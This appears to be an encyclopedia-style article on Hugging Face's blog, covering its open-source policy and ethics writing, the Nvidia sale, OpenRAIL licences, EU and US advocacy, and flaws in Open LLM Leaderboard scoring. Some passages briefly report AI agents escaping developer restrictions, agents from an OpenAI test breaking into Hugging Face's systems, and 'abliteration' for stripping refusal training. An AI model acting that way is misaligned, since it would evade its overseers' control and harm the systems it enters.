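# The Hugging Face Blog on Open-Source AI Policy and Ethics

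## What the Hugging Face blog is and who writes it

Hugging Face is an American company that runs the Hub, the largest website for sharing AI models. Three French entrepreneurs, Clément Delangue, Julien Chaumond and Thomas Wolf, founded it in New York in 2016 to make a chatbot for teenagers. They later released the model behind the chatbot as open-source software, and the company became a platform for other people's machine learning work. The Hub hosts models, datasets and Spaces, which are demos that run a model in the browser. Jensen Huang (2026), chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that the Hub had more than 3 million models, 500,000 datasets, 1 million applications and 18 million users in September 2026. Nvidia had just agreed to buy the company.

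Some of Hugging Face's roughly 250 employees write on the company's blog about how developers should release and test AI and how governments should regulate it. They generally hold that AI can be both open and responsible. The blog has many more engineering tutorials and product announcements than posts of this kind. Outsiders wrote many of those, so a reader looking for the company's position has to check who wrote each post.

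### Open weights and open source

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model's output is good. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. StorageReview explains that an organisation can run such a model on its own infrastructure, which it cannot do with a proprietary service. Downloading the weights does not give access to the training data or training code, which many developers keep private.

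A fully open-source model comes with those too. People disagree about how much of the data the developer must release. In October 2024, the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, adopted a definition for AI that requires the code, the parameters and detailed information about the data, but not the data themselves.

A researcher who has only a model's weights can test it for bias, measure its energy use or retrain it for a new purpose, but can't check whether the test questions were already in the training data or whose writing the developer used. The blog tends to use "open source" in its titles whether or not the developer has released the training data, so an argument that openness allows outside scrutiny may be much stronger for some models than for others.

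### Who can publish

Official posts are the oldest kind. Hugging Face keeps them as files in a public repository on the code-hosting site GitHub, and their web addresses contain no user name. Community articles appear under an individual user's name, and team articles appear under an organisation's name. Hugging Face's *Yay! Organizations can now publish blog Articles* (2025) announced the team option on 20 January for customers of its Enterprise plan.

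The conditions for the two newer kinds are mostly about payment. According to *Blog Articles*, Hugging Face's help page for authors, an individual needs a confirmed email address and either a PRO subscription or edit rights in an organisation on a Team or Enterprise plan. An organisation needs one of those plans itself. The help page mentions no review before publication, and it does not cover official posts. Its rule is that an article should either explain a concept in AI science or engineering, or announce an open-source release. One of its examples of a suitable explanation is a guide to "abliteration", a technique for removing a model's trained tendency to refuse requests. Essays on consent or European law fit neither category, but the company's own ethicists publish many of them, so the rule can't be very strict.

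An article's placement on the site is a poor guide to whether Hugging Face endorses it. According to a notice on the company's listing page, *Community Blog & Articles*, new articles from Team or Enterprise organisations "will get promoted to the main section". A paying customer's announcement can therefore appear next to the company's own posts.

Official posts and articles that staff publish under the company's organisation account are the safest to read as the company's view. Articles under an employee's personal account are harder to classify. Hugging Face's formal response to the US government's 2025 research and development plan, for example, appears under the personal account of Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher. Whether the company includes a text among its policy materials is a better test than the text's address.

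Policy and ethics make up a small part of the blog. In June 2026 the listing page showed 20 articles, including three from Nvidia, and none was about either subject. One listing can't give a percentage for the whole blog, but Hugging Face's list of its own ethics and society work contains 31 blog posts from January to November 2025, or roughly three a month. About a third concern energy and the environment, another third deal with consent, privacy and people's relationships with chatbots, and the rest cover regulation, labour, the open-model economy and similar subjects.

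### The newsletter and its authors

Hugging Face's ethics writing first took a regular form with *Ethics and Society Newsletter #1*, dated 22 September 2022. Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of the 2019 paper that proposed model cards (documents that state a model's intended uses, training, test results and limits), signed it on behalf of the "Ethics and Society regulars". This was an open group of employees from across the company. They called it critical that they were not a dedicated team, because everyone should be responsible for the ethical stakes of the work. They declined to offer a general list of values, preferring to publish their reasoning project by project. They planned an issue for every equinox and solstice.

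Six more issues followed:

- No. 2 (December 2022) was about bias in machine learning systems.
- No. 3 (March 2023) set out what the company meant by "ethical openness".
- No. 4 (June 2023) covered bias in models that turn text into images.
- No. 5 (September 2023) reported on the company's policy work in Washington.
- No. 6 (June 2024) was about data quality.
- No. 7 (January 2025) argued against building fully autonomous AI agents.

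The seasonal schedule held for a year, then the gaps between issues grew to nine and seven months. The company's list, which runs to November 2025, includes no eighth issue. By then, most of the writing had moved to personal accounts, where 27 of the 31 posts from 2025 appeared. Five people wrote most of them.

| Author | Subjects in 2025 | Posts | Latest in the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giada Pistilli | Consent, privacy, AI companions | 10 | 13 November |
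| Sasha Luccioni | Energy use and environmental cost | 8 | 5 November |
| Lucie-Aimée Kaffee | EU rules, digital sovereignty, labour | 3 | 20 August |
| Avijit Ghosh | The Hub's ecosystem, US research policy, public data | 3 | 15 July |
| Yacine Jernite | The EU AI Act | 1 | 4 August |

These counts use the account in each post's address, so they omit co-authors and understate some people's share. They are also weak evidence about who still works there, since people can stop posting without leaving. In November 2023, Irene Solaiman was head of global policy and Mitchell was chief ethics scientist. The clearest sign of continuity is that Solaiman was still publishing under the company's name in about March 2026, when she posted a survey of open-source AI on the Hub. The survey's topic is typical of the company's recent articles. Of the eight latest that Hugging Face showed under its own account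 in May 2026, five described the open-AI ecosystem, several with a focus on China, and none was mainly about ethics.

Hugging Face's policy page lists 36 submissions, statements and guides for American, European and British policymakers, dated from June 2022 to March 2026. It describes AI policy as work that crosses departments and draws on researchers, engineers and lawyers, "instead of being part of a vertical communications or global affairs organization". This arrangement probably makes the posts better informed, because the people who write them also build datasets and run tests. But the posts are not independent, because the researchers who write about openness work for a business that depends on it. The policy page says the company champions "responsible openness".

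### How release posts bring in readers

Most people come to the blog to find out how to use a model. When a developer releases a major open-weight model, Hugging Face staff often publish a post the same day that describes the model and gives the code to run and adapt it. "Welcome Gemma 4", about Google's family of open-weight models, came out on 2 April 2026 with seven named authors. In one Hugging Face listing, it had 918 upvotes, while a company article from February on the future of the open-source ecosystem had 54. Upvotes are a crude measure of readership, and not every release post gets so many. One from later in April, about the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4, had 52.

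The site's design helps posts about models in another way. When an article mentions a model that its author owns, Hugging Face automatically links to the article from the model's page, where anyone who comes to download the model can see it. An essay on consent usually has no model page to link to it, so it depends on readers who already visit the blog for something else.

Some posts both teach and advocate. In December 2023 Clémentine Fourrier, who worked on the company's leaderboard, a public ranking of open language models by test scores, published "2023, year of open LLMs". It covers the year's releases, including Meta's LLaMA and the first model from the French company Mistral, and explains how people outside the large laboratories fine-tuned, compressed and merged them. It reads as a history with some technical teaching, but it is also a fairly effective case for open weights, since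 nearly all the outside work it describes required a copy of the parameters.

### The business, and the sale to Nvidia

Hugging Face hosts public models for free and charges for related services such as subscriptions, private storage and computing. One article on the June 2026 listing announced a multi-million-dollar deal in which the American AI developer Arcee moved its storage from Amazon to Hugging Face. Free models attract developers, and some of their employers become customers. A law that made companies reluctant to release weights would reduce the supply of models and hurt this business. The company's arguments against such laws may still be right, but on their own they deserve less trust than a post with data or code that others can check.

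Investors value this position highly. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*, reports that Hugging Face has raised $395 million in total, was valued at $4.5 billion in 2023 and has annualised revenue of $150 million. Nvidia, already an investor, offered another $500 million in 2025 at a valuation of $7 billion, and Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face turned it down. A year later, Hugging Face agreed to sell itself to Nvidia for about 86 times its annualised revenue.

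Nvidia announced the agreement on 3 September 2026, weeks after AI agents from an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face's systems. About $11.9 billion of the $12.93 billion goes to shareholders. Fox Business' *Nvidia to buy AI platform Hugging Face for nearly $13B* reports that up to $1 billion is for equity awards to keep employees who join Nvidia. The companies expect to complete the sale in the first half of 2027, according to a securities filing that Fortune (2026) cites.

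In his announcement, Huang promised that Hugging Face would remain "an open platform for the entire AI ecosystem". It will keep its brand and continue to support models from every developer, as well as rival clouds and chips, and nobody will have to use Nvidia hardware to build on it. Nvidia has a reason to want more open models, since anyone who downloads one needs hardware to run it. Nvidia is also, by Huang's account, the largest contributor to the Hub, with more than 500 models and 250 datasets.

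DW reported that Delangue told CNBC the aim was to run an "independently neutral platform within the Nvidia team". Not everyone is reassured. NitrAI, a Hub user, wrote in *My (really ugly) thoughts on NVIDIA acquiring Hugging Face* that the appeal had always been a neutral place to develop and test models on any chip. Channel Insider's *Nvidia Buys Hugging Face in $12.9 Billion AI Deal* raised the same doubt, noting that a platform for decentralised AI would now belong to one of the industry's most powerful companies. Even with every option left available, an owner could subtly favour some by deciding which hardware is the default or which models appear first.

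Huang made no commitment in his announcement about the blog or what the policy and ethics staff may publish. This matters because much of their work concerns Nvidia's business. Luccioni's posts in 2025 compared the energy use and rental prices of graphics chips, a market Nvidia dominates, and the company's list includes a paper on the environmental damage from making and using one Nvidia chip, the A100. After the sale, the researchers would be Nvidia employees and might own Nvidia shares.

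Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face is not yet final. On 28 October 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters story, based on two unnamed sources, that the US Justice Department was asking how the deal would affect competition. Officials wanted to know whether it would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and whether Nvidia could use the platform to hurt rivals. The department declined to comment. On 4 December, *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the timetable had not changed and that the deal still needed clearance from regulators.

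## Arguments about release rules and advice to governments

Hugging Face's policy staff treat release as a range of choices, and much of their advice to governments depends on that view. Irene Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, set out six levels of access to a generative model:

- Fully closed: only the developer can use or study the model. Google's image generator Imagen was one.
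- Staged: the developer releases the model in steps and looks for misuse between them. OpenAI took nine months to release the four sizes of GPT-2 in 2019.
- Hosted: people use the model through a website or app, as with the image generator Midjourney.
- API: other people's programs send requests to the model, and the developer can log them, limit their number and block users.
- Downloadable: people can copy the weights, sometimes only after the developer approves them.
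- Fully open: the weights, training data and code are all public.

The more open a release is, the more of the model outsiders can examine and the less control the developer has over its use. Solaiman asks developers to weigh the danger of misuse against the danger of leaving a powerful technology to a few companies, but she does not conclude that every model should be fully open.

The first argument for openness is that it lets outsiders find faults that developers miss or have reason to play down. Some tests need the model's weights. Hugging Face's *Response to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration Request for Comments*, sent to that US agency (the NTIA) in March 2024, gives several examples. To measure a model's energy use, a researcher has to run it on hardware she controls. To check whether it has memorised private text, she may need internal values that an API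 doesn't return. The company behind an API can also change the model at any time, so she may be unable to repeat her own result.

Some scrutiny is possible without access to a model's weights. Solaiman recounts that Meta withdrew the online demo of Galactica, its model for scientific text, within three days because members of the public had pointed out its risks. For many other questions, the training data matter more than the weights, and Hugging Face told the NTIA that datasets are often the most practical thing to study.

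Solaiman also argues that closed models concentrate power. Only a few rich companies can build the largest models, and if nobody else can change them, those companies decide how the models behave for everyone. Open weights let a university or a small firm adapt a model for its own purposes. Solaiman admits that the largest models won't run on ordinary computers, so many people who are free to download one still can't use it.

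### Rules for responsible release

The blog's proposals for release are mostly meant to keep this access while reducing the harm. The simplest proposal is documentation. Hugging Face encourages a model card for every model and told the NTIA that it requires documentation for anything with more than 10,000 downloads. Groups of researchers have also written ethical charters for their own projects, including BigScience, in which more than 1,000 researchers built the multilingual language model BLOOM, and a Hugging Face team working on models that combine text and images.

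Other proposals concern data. BigCode, a project led by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, trained the code-writing model StarCoder on public code. It built an app, Am I In The Stack, that let programmers opt out, but they had to hear about the app first and opt out themselves. In "Training Data Transparency in AI" (2023), Yacine Jernite argued that developers should have to tell the public what their training data contain. "AI Watermarking 101" (2024) explains how developers can hide a signal in generated images, text or sound so that software can recognise them later.

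### OpenRAIL

The most ambitious of these proposals is a licence that makes responsible use legally enforceable. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020), by Danish Contractor, Daniel McDuff and others, proposed that each developer list the uses it objected to, so that anyone who ignored the list would breach the licence. BigScience used the idea for BLOOM in 2022. So many people then asked whether BLOOM was open that the drafters, who included Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis of Hugging Face, wrote a general version with a clearer name, OpenRAIL-M. "Open" means that people may use and share the model free of charge, "RAIL" stands for Responsible AI License, and "M" stands for "model".

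The RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* describes how the licence's restrictions carry over to later models. If a company fine-tunes a model released under this licence to answer customers' questions and publishes the result, it can choose any licence for the new model as long as it includes the original list of forbidden uses. Anyone who builds on the new model has to do the same. They may add restrictions but not remove any, according to the RAIL Initiative's *From RAIL to Open RAIL*. Copyleft software licences work in a similar way, except that they require modified versions to stay open, while OpenRAIL only requires them to keep the prohibitions.

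BigScience's list forbids using a model "to defame, disparage or otherwise harass others". It also forbids medical advice, which a hospital might have good reason to generate. Someone who thinks a forbidden use is harmless can ask the licensor for an exception.

A licence that forbids certain uses, however sensibly, is not open source by the usual definition. It contradicts the free-software movement's first freedom, which is to run a program for any purpose. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) accepts this, although it favours such licences. The Open Source Initiative's *On the emerging landscape of open AI* treats whether the definition should change as the more important question. The Initiative's 2024 definition of open-source AI kept the freedom to use a system for any purpose.

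Enforcement is a bigger problem than the name. The drafters leave enforcement to the licensor and admit that the restrictions alone may not be enough. A licensor first has to discover the misuse, which happens on someone else's computer. A code scanner can detect a model in a project but may not show what people do with it. McDuff and colleagues call the tools for tracking adherence "severely lacking". If the licensor finds a violation, it has to pay for a lawsuit over clauses that no court had tested as of May 2025.

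It may be unclear who can sue. The lawyer Kyle Mitchell (2023), in *Open RAIL M Unclear*, imagined that BigScience releases a model, another company improves it and someone uses the improved version to harass him. He couldn't tell from the licence whether he or BigScience could sue the harasser, or whether BigScience could sue the company for doing nothing.

In practice the restrictions seldom reach the finished software. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) collected the licences of 1.6 million models on the Hub and followed the popular ones into about 136,000 software projects. Where a model's licence restricted its use in this way, the project using it kept a licence of that type in only 0.4% of cases. The study measured whether projects passed the terms on, not whether they put the models to forbidden uses, and it is arguable whether a program that merely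 calls a model has to pass them on. Still, when the terms are dropped, people using the software may not know which uses are forbidden.

Carelessness explains some of this. Permissive licences require little more than including the licence text and a copyright notice, yet *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that only 4.2% of the permissively licensed models in its sample included the full text.

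Developers seem to have become less keen on use restrictions. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, counted about 40,000 repositories with licences containing such restrictions at the end of 2023, when these licences covered more than 20% of models. By May 2025 they covered about 79,000 models, or 12.1% of the nearly 650,000 licensed models on the Hub, while 61.5% had ordinary open-source licences. If the two counts are comparable, the number with use restrictions roughly doubled while their share of models fell by almost half.

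Muñoz Ferrandis told Analytics India Magazine that he expected large companies to adopt this kind of licensing. Meta and Google did attach lists of forbidden uses to their Llama and Gemma models. The Chinese developer DeepSeek put use restrictions on its V3 model but later released R1 under the permissive MIT licence.

### Weights that nobody can recall

The most serious objection to open weights is that a developer can't take them back. If someone finds a dangerous capability in a model behind an API, the developer can block it for every user. A developer who has released the weights can publish a safer version, but anyone with the old file can keep using it, retrain it until it stops refusing requests, or delete the filter that came with it. Solaiman concedes that downloads make safety controls easier to disable, and adds that gated access is unreliable for downloadable models because approved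 users can pass the files on. Even a cautious plan can fail. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

Hugging Face told the NTIA in its reply that a platform can still make a bad model much harder to get. It can add a warning, restrict downloads, steer users to a safer model or remove the files. The company had already acted against GPT-4chan, a model prone to producing harassing text, and against models that copied people's voices or likenesses without consent. It also pointed out that a company may be reluctant to withdraw a closed model that it has built into a popular product. Hugging Face admitted that when people share files directly, for example by torrent, updates and removals would often depend on other channels.

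This is a reasonable response to casual misuse, since most people won't search for a model that has disappeared from the main site, but it does little to stop a determined attacker, who needs only one copy.

The company's better argument is that open weights often add little danger, since a government could train its own model and users can trick closed models into answering harmful requests. Hugging Face also said that open weights would be the greater risk if the misuse required fine-tuning that an API doesn't allow, software could easily recognise malicious content, and the closed model's safeguards withstood simple tricks. This is a fair test, but by it, open models become relatively more dangerous as companies improve the safeguards on closed ones.

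### Requests to the US government

The earliest submission that Hugging Face lists, from June 2022, concerned the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a plan to give researchers computing power and data that few of them could afford. In June 2023 Clem Delangue told a House committee that open science and open-source AI were in line with American values and interests. The same month, the company answered an NTIA consultation on accountability and asked for checks at every stage of development rather than only at deployment.

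The NTIA's 2024 consultation dealt directly with open weights. President Biden had ordered the agency to study their risks and benefits, and his order used 10²⁶ training operations as a threshold for reporting. Hugging Face asked the government to:

- start with voluntary reporting, in which developers disclose which repeatable tests they have run;
- avoid any single dividing line, such as the amount of computing used in training;
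- require transparency for all commercial products;
- look harder at models that run on very large amounts of cloud computing, including through security audits;
- choose one accountable body for standards and fund it properly, with the standards agency NIST as the obvious candidate;
- give public-interest researchers both access to models and the computing power to study them.

The extra scrutiny would have fallen mainly on companies that serve models to huge numbers of users, and many of those companies develop closed models. That suits Hugging Face's business, but it is also sensible to look hardest at the most widely used systems.

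In its July 2024 report to the President, the NTIA advised against restricting open weights for the time being. It proposed that the government collect evidence, evaluate models and prepare to act if the risks grew. This was close to what Hugging Face wanted, except that the agency left open the option of restrictions later. The similarity doesn't show that Hugging Face influenced the report, since the NTIA (2024) received 332 written comments, and many other companies and researchers also opposed restrictions. Evidence of influence would be something like an unusual request that only Hugging Face made and the agency adopted, or an official's account of how the agency decided.

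By March 2025 the Trump White House was asking for ideas for its AI Action Plan. Hugging Face's *Response to Request for Information* (2025) presented openness as a source of American leadership. The company mainly requested money and infrastructure. It asked the government to fully implement and expand NAIRR, reserve part of its publicly funded computing for open-source projects, and give tax incentives to organisations that contribute to public datasets. It also asked the government to pay for research on smaller, more efficient models and develop federal standards for measuring their energy use, similar to the Energy Star label. On security, the company wanted documentation standards, shared evaluations with open data and tools, and more capacity for agencies to build their own systems.

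The blog's summary, Hugging Face's *Response to the White House AI Action Plan RFI* (2025), opens with model performance, citing the company's own 7-billion-parameter model, OlympicCoder, which beat Anthropic's Claude 3.7 on complex coding tasks. A specialised model's win on one kind of problem is weak evidence that open models in general had caught up with closed ones.

In 2024 Hugging Face called non-consensual intimate imagery the most serious and pressing risk of new models, but its 2025 response doesn't mention such imagery.

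The White House plan, published in July 2025, encouraged open-source and open-weight AI, supported NAIRR and called for better scientific datasets and evaluations, all of which Hugging Face had asked for. It did not include the company's proposed tax incentive for public data or energy standards. The parts that matched Hugging Face's requests also fitted the administration's existing aim of competing with China, so they are poor evidence that the company changed anyone's mind.

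### The EU AI Act

In Europe, Hugging Face worked in a coalition with Creative Commons, GitHub and three smaller groups. Hugging Face's *Open ML Considerations in the EU AI Act* (2023) lists the coalition's five requests. The groups wanted a clear definition of AI components and no duties for people who merely share open-source components in a public repository. They also wanted the new AI Office to work with open-source developers, researchers to be allowed to run limited real-world tests, and the rules for large general models to take account of open development. In the full paper, EleutherAI's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, the coalition pointed out that other EU policies already made allowances for open source.

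The final Act gave them part of what they asked for. Developers of open-source general-purpose models don't have to give the AI Office technical documentation unless the model presents a "systemic risk" (Center for Data Innovation, *The EU's AI Act Creates Regulatory Complexity for Open Source AI*, 2024). The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the kind of threshold Hugging Face was opposing in Washington. Every developer of a general-purpose model, open or not, must publish a summary of the model's training content and have a policy for complying with copyright law. The Act also exempts research before a product reaches the market, but not real-world testing.

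Hugging Face's *Open Source Developers Guide to the EU AI Act* (2024) explains the duties that apply to most models on the Hub and suggests tools for meeting them, such as model cards and watermarks. It also advises developers to check whether their licence fits the Act's definition of open source, which requires that people can freely use the model. Models released under OpenRAIL licences may not meet that requirement.

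The guide has had a visible effect on developers rather than lawmakers. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* builds on it, and MLex's *Hugging Face releases EU AI Act guide for open-source developers* (2025) reports a later version that Hugging Face wrote with the Linux Foundation and Mozilla.

Hugging Face had less success with the code of practice that sets out duties for the riskiest models. A draft required developers to assess four dangers: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. In its *Comments on the Third Code of Practice Draft* (2025), Hugging Face accepted the requirement for cyberattacks but wanted the other three moved to an optional list, arguing that small developers had no scientifically agreed way to test for them. It also asked for more public disclosure.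 The final code made all four assessments mandatory.

### Limits on AI agents

The same comments describe loss of control as "closer to a science-fiction scenario" than to a plausible hazard. That is odd, because a month earlier four of the company's researchers had written a paper about systems that could override human control. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, expanded on a newsletter from January, Hugging Face's *AI Agents Are Here. What Now?* (2025). An agent, in this sense, is a program that makes its own plan for reaching a goal and carries out the steps. Mitchell and colleagues distinguish five levels by how much the model decides:

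| Level | What the model decides | Who is in control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | People |
| Router | Which of several prepared paths the program takes | People decide how things happen, the system when |
| Tool call | Which tool to run and with what inputs | People decide what happens, the system how |
| Multi-step agent | What to do next and whether to continue | People decide which functions exist, the system does the rest |
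| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | The system |

Mitchell and colleagues draw the line before the last level because, at the first four, developers control the code that an agent can use and can, for example, stop it from communicating with outsiders. At the last level, an agent writes and runs its own code, so it can do things its developers never foresaw, including getting around their restrictions. They compare this with a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and it took people checking other warning systems to discover the error.

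Mitchell and colleagues collected claims about agents from products, surveys, research and news, and sorted the benefits and risks under 14 values such as privacy, safety and efficiency. They did not measure how often agents at each level of autonomy cause harm, so the claim that risk rises with autonomy rests on reasoning. They also found that some benefits, such as assistance to users, grow with autonomy, so it is surprising that they see "no clear benefit" in the highest level. Supporters of full autonomy hope it will help solve problems like climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control even over a system that could do this.

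The definition is harder to defend because it is inconsistent. In the text, a fully autonomous agent runs code "beyond predefined constraints", but in the table it only has to create and run new code. Any coding assistant that writes a program and tests it would meet the table's definition. So would many agents built with smolagents, a Hugging Face library that lets a model write its actions as Python code, although by default the library limits what that code can import. The limits are presumably what matters, and the argument would be stronger if the paper specified how tight they must be.

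Such a rule is also hard to apply to open weights, because whoever downloads a model decides what software to connect it to and how much freedom to give it.

### Openness and cybersecurity

Hugging Face returned to the subject of agents in April 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that can find and exploit weaknesses in software. In *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), Hugging Face staff wrote that Mythos seemed capable of nearly full autonomy, which they had advised against "due to the potential loss of control". They recommended semi-autonomous agents for defence, with a fixed list of permitted actions and human approval for certain steps. An organisation could run these agents on its own machines using open software, so its security staff could see what an agent did and why.

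Their larger claim is that openness helps defenders. Before attackers exploit a weakness, defenders have to detect it, confirm it, coordinate a response and distribute the repair. A single company does all of this for closed software, while many people can share the work for open software. Secrecy also protects closed programs less than it used to, because AI is getting better at working out what a program does without its source code. If open models can do what attackers' models do, defenders who can't afford a large commercial system can still test their own software.

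The argument is stronger for open software than for open weights. When volunteers repair an open program, its users can install the repair to remove the weakness. An open model that finds weaknesses gives attackers the same help as defenders, and an attacker may need only one weakness that nobody has repaired yet. The staff expected attackers to build such models anyway, which is probably right, but which side benefits more then depends on how quickly each can use them. The staff gave no figures on this. Three months later, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's own systems.

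## Tests and training experiments published on the blog

Hugging Face staff also publish tests and training experiments, usually with the code and data so readers can check the results. The best known is the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked open language models from 2023 to 2025.

Hugging Face's model leaderboard began as an internal tool. Its researchers wanted to compare several published models and found it almost impossible. According to *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* (2024), developers reported scores without the code behind them and often chose the prompts that suited their own model. The researchers decided to give every model the same questions in the same order. Anyone could submit a model, and Hugging Face ran the tests on spare machines. More than 2 million people visited the site in ten months.

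A high rank on the leaderboard was free advertising. In 2023, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi promoted its Falcon model as the best on it. Hobbyists also competed by fine-tuning and merging other people's models. Some models near the top had gone through more than 20 such steps, and hardly anyone used them.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, accused Hugging Face of misleading open-source developers with these rankings. *In defense of the open LLM leaderboard*, published in Interconnects by Nathan Lambert, who worked at Hugging Face in 2023, replied that open models were making real progress. They probably were, but some developers were also training models on test questions. In 2024, Hugging Face found that questions from two of its benchmarks had ended up in the data people used for fine-tuning.

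### One benchmark, three scores

In June 2023 users noticed that Meta's LLaMA had a far lower MMLU score on the leaderboard than in Meta's own paper. MMLU is a set of four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. In a discussion thread called *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, one user blamed the way the scoring program split up text and estimated that a newer version would add about 5 points.

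Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* (2023) explained that people were using three different programs to score MMLU. The Berkeley researchers who devised the benchmark had written one, which Meta adapted for its own paper. Stanford had another, HELM, and the leaderboard used a third, the Evaluation Harness, from the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI.

A language model doesn't tick a box. It reads a text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and a programmer has to decide how to turn those probabilities into an answer. All three programs showed the model five solved examples and then the question, with small differences in wording. They differed mainly in what they counted as an answer:

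- Berkeley's program looked only at the letters A, B, C and D and took the most probable one, even if the model would rather have written something else.
- HELM took the most probable token of all. If that was "Zygote" instead of the right letter, the model got no point.
- The Harness calculated the probability of each complete answer, such as "C. The second pharyngeal arch", and took the most probable.

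The Harness's method can put long answers at a disadvantage, because the probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If every token has a probability of one half, a four-token answer gets 1/16 and an eight-token answer gets 1/256. A programmer can correct for this by averaging the logarithms of the tokens' probabilities.

The choice of program made a large difference:

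| Model | HELM | Berkeley | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 0.637 | 0.636 | 0.488 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.583 | 0.584 | 0.457 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.571 | 0.558 | 0.527 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 0.256 | 0.262 | 0.333 |

Falcon-40B scored higher than LLaMA-65B with the Harness, but lower than even the smaller LLaMA-30B with either of the other programs. A team that had reproduced LLaMA-65B perfectly could have scored 0.49 with the Harness instead of the published 0.64 and wrongly concluded that its training had failed.

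GPT-NeoX-20B, an older model, did no better than guessing on two of the programs but rather better on the Harness. A weak model may not have learned to connect a letter with the option beside it, even though it can pick out the more plausible option. *What is model evaluation about?* (2025), part of Hugging Face's guidebook to testing models, supports this explanation, stating that models learn to handle lettered options only after a lot of training.

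None of the three methods is simply right. Berkeley's may help weak models too much by ruling out every other reply, and it needs probabilities that closed models often don't reveal. EleutherAI's volunteers changed the Harness to match Berkeley's program, and Hugging Face began rescoring the leaderboard. In the guidebook, Hugging Face advises developers to claim only that a model is "the best on these samples for this specific task".

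### More faults in the scoring

Later that year Hugging Face added DROP, a benchmark in which a model reads a paragraph and then has to count, sort or calculate. Most models scored below 10 out of 100, including some that did well on everything else. *Open LLM Leaderboard: DROP deep dive* (2023) traced the low scores to two faults.

The scoring program converted numbers to a standard form, so that 10 became 10.0, and then compared the words in the model's answer with those in the correct one. If the model wrote "10" and then started a new line, the program didn't recognise it as a number and left it as 10, which didn't match the 10.0 in the correct answer.

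The program also cut off each answer at the first full stop. It shortened 12.25 to 12, so no model got credit for a decimal answer. Good models lost points for extra words, because they imitated the examples and wrote a new question after their answer, and the program counted everything up to the next full stop as part of the answer.

When the staff cut the saved answers at the first line break instead, the DROP scores agreed well with the models' other results. Correcting the scores properly meant rerunning more than half of the examples, and the update that added DROP and two other benchmarks had already taken eight years of GPU time. The faults were in DROP's official scoring code, which EleutherAI had copied faithfully. Hugging Face removed DROP three weeks after adding it.

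### The harder version and the end of the leaderboard

By June 2024 the best models had reached human level on three of the original benchmarks, and Hugging Face replaced the whole set. The new tests were:

- MMLU-Pro, a revision of MMLU with up to ten options and fewer faulty questions;
- GPQA, science questions that experts wrote to be hard for anyone outside their field, with gated access to keep them out of training data;
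- MuSR, long puzzles such as murder mysteries;
- the hardest problems from MATH, a collection of school competition questions;
- IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions about format;
- BIG-Bench Hard, 23 tasks in logic, arithmetic and language.

Hugging Face also changed how it averaged the results, so that guessing would earn nothing:

adjusted score = 100 × (raw score − chance score) / (100 − chance score)

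Suppose model A scores 0 on a written test and 52 on a test with two options per question, while model B scores 10 and 40. A has the higher raw average, 26 to 25. But guessing would score about 50 on the second test. If that test is rescaled so that chance counts as 0 and a perfect score as 100, A's 52 becomes 4 and B's 40 counts as 0. B then has the higher average, 5 to 2, which is fairer because neither model scored much above chance on the second test. Qwen2-72B-Instruct, from the Chinese company Alibaba, came first on the new leaderboard with only 43 points.

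The new version also had faults. In *Normalization for MMLU-Pro doesn't make sense*, the user ekurtic pointed out that the normalization assumed every MMLU-Pro question had ten options, when about 17% had fewer. The maintainers agreed.

The mathematics test was worse, because the program often gave no credit for a correct answer unless the model ended with an exact sentence. It also couldn't match 1/3 with 0.333333. In February 2025, Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* reported new scores for all 3,751 models submitted since June 2024. On average, they had solved 61 more of the 1,324 problems than the old program recognised, a gain of 4.66 points. Scores for DeepSeek's models almost tripled, because these models usually put their answers in a box that the old program couldn't read.

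Users were able to notice several of these errors because the scoring code and questions were public. This is good evidence for the company's argument that openness lets outsiders find errors. But the mathematics error lasted about eight months on the Hub's most popular leaderboard, and anyone who chose a model by its rank during that time may have chosen badly.

A month later the leaderboard closed. By then it had tested more than 11,000 models by one Hugging Face count and 13,000 by another. In a post on the Hub on 14 March 2025, the user burtenshaw called it "completed, retired, dead" and argued that sharing the work among many groups was more sustainable than having one company test everything. The limits of fixed tests probably contributed to the closure too. That spring the leaderboard's maintainer, Fourrier (2025), noted in the slides *Panorama of LM evaluations* that realistic uses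 of chat and reasoning models are hard to test this way and that the questions leak into training data.

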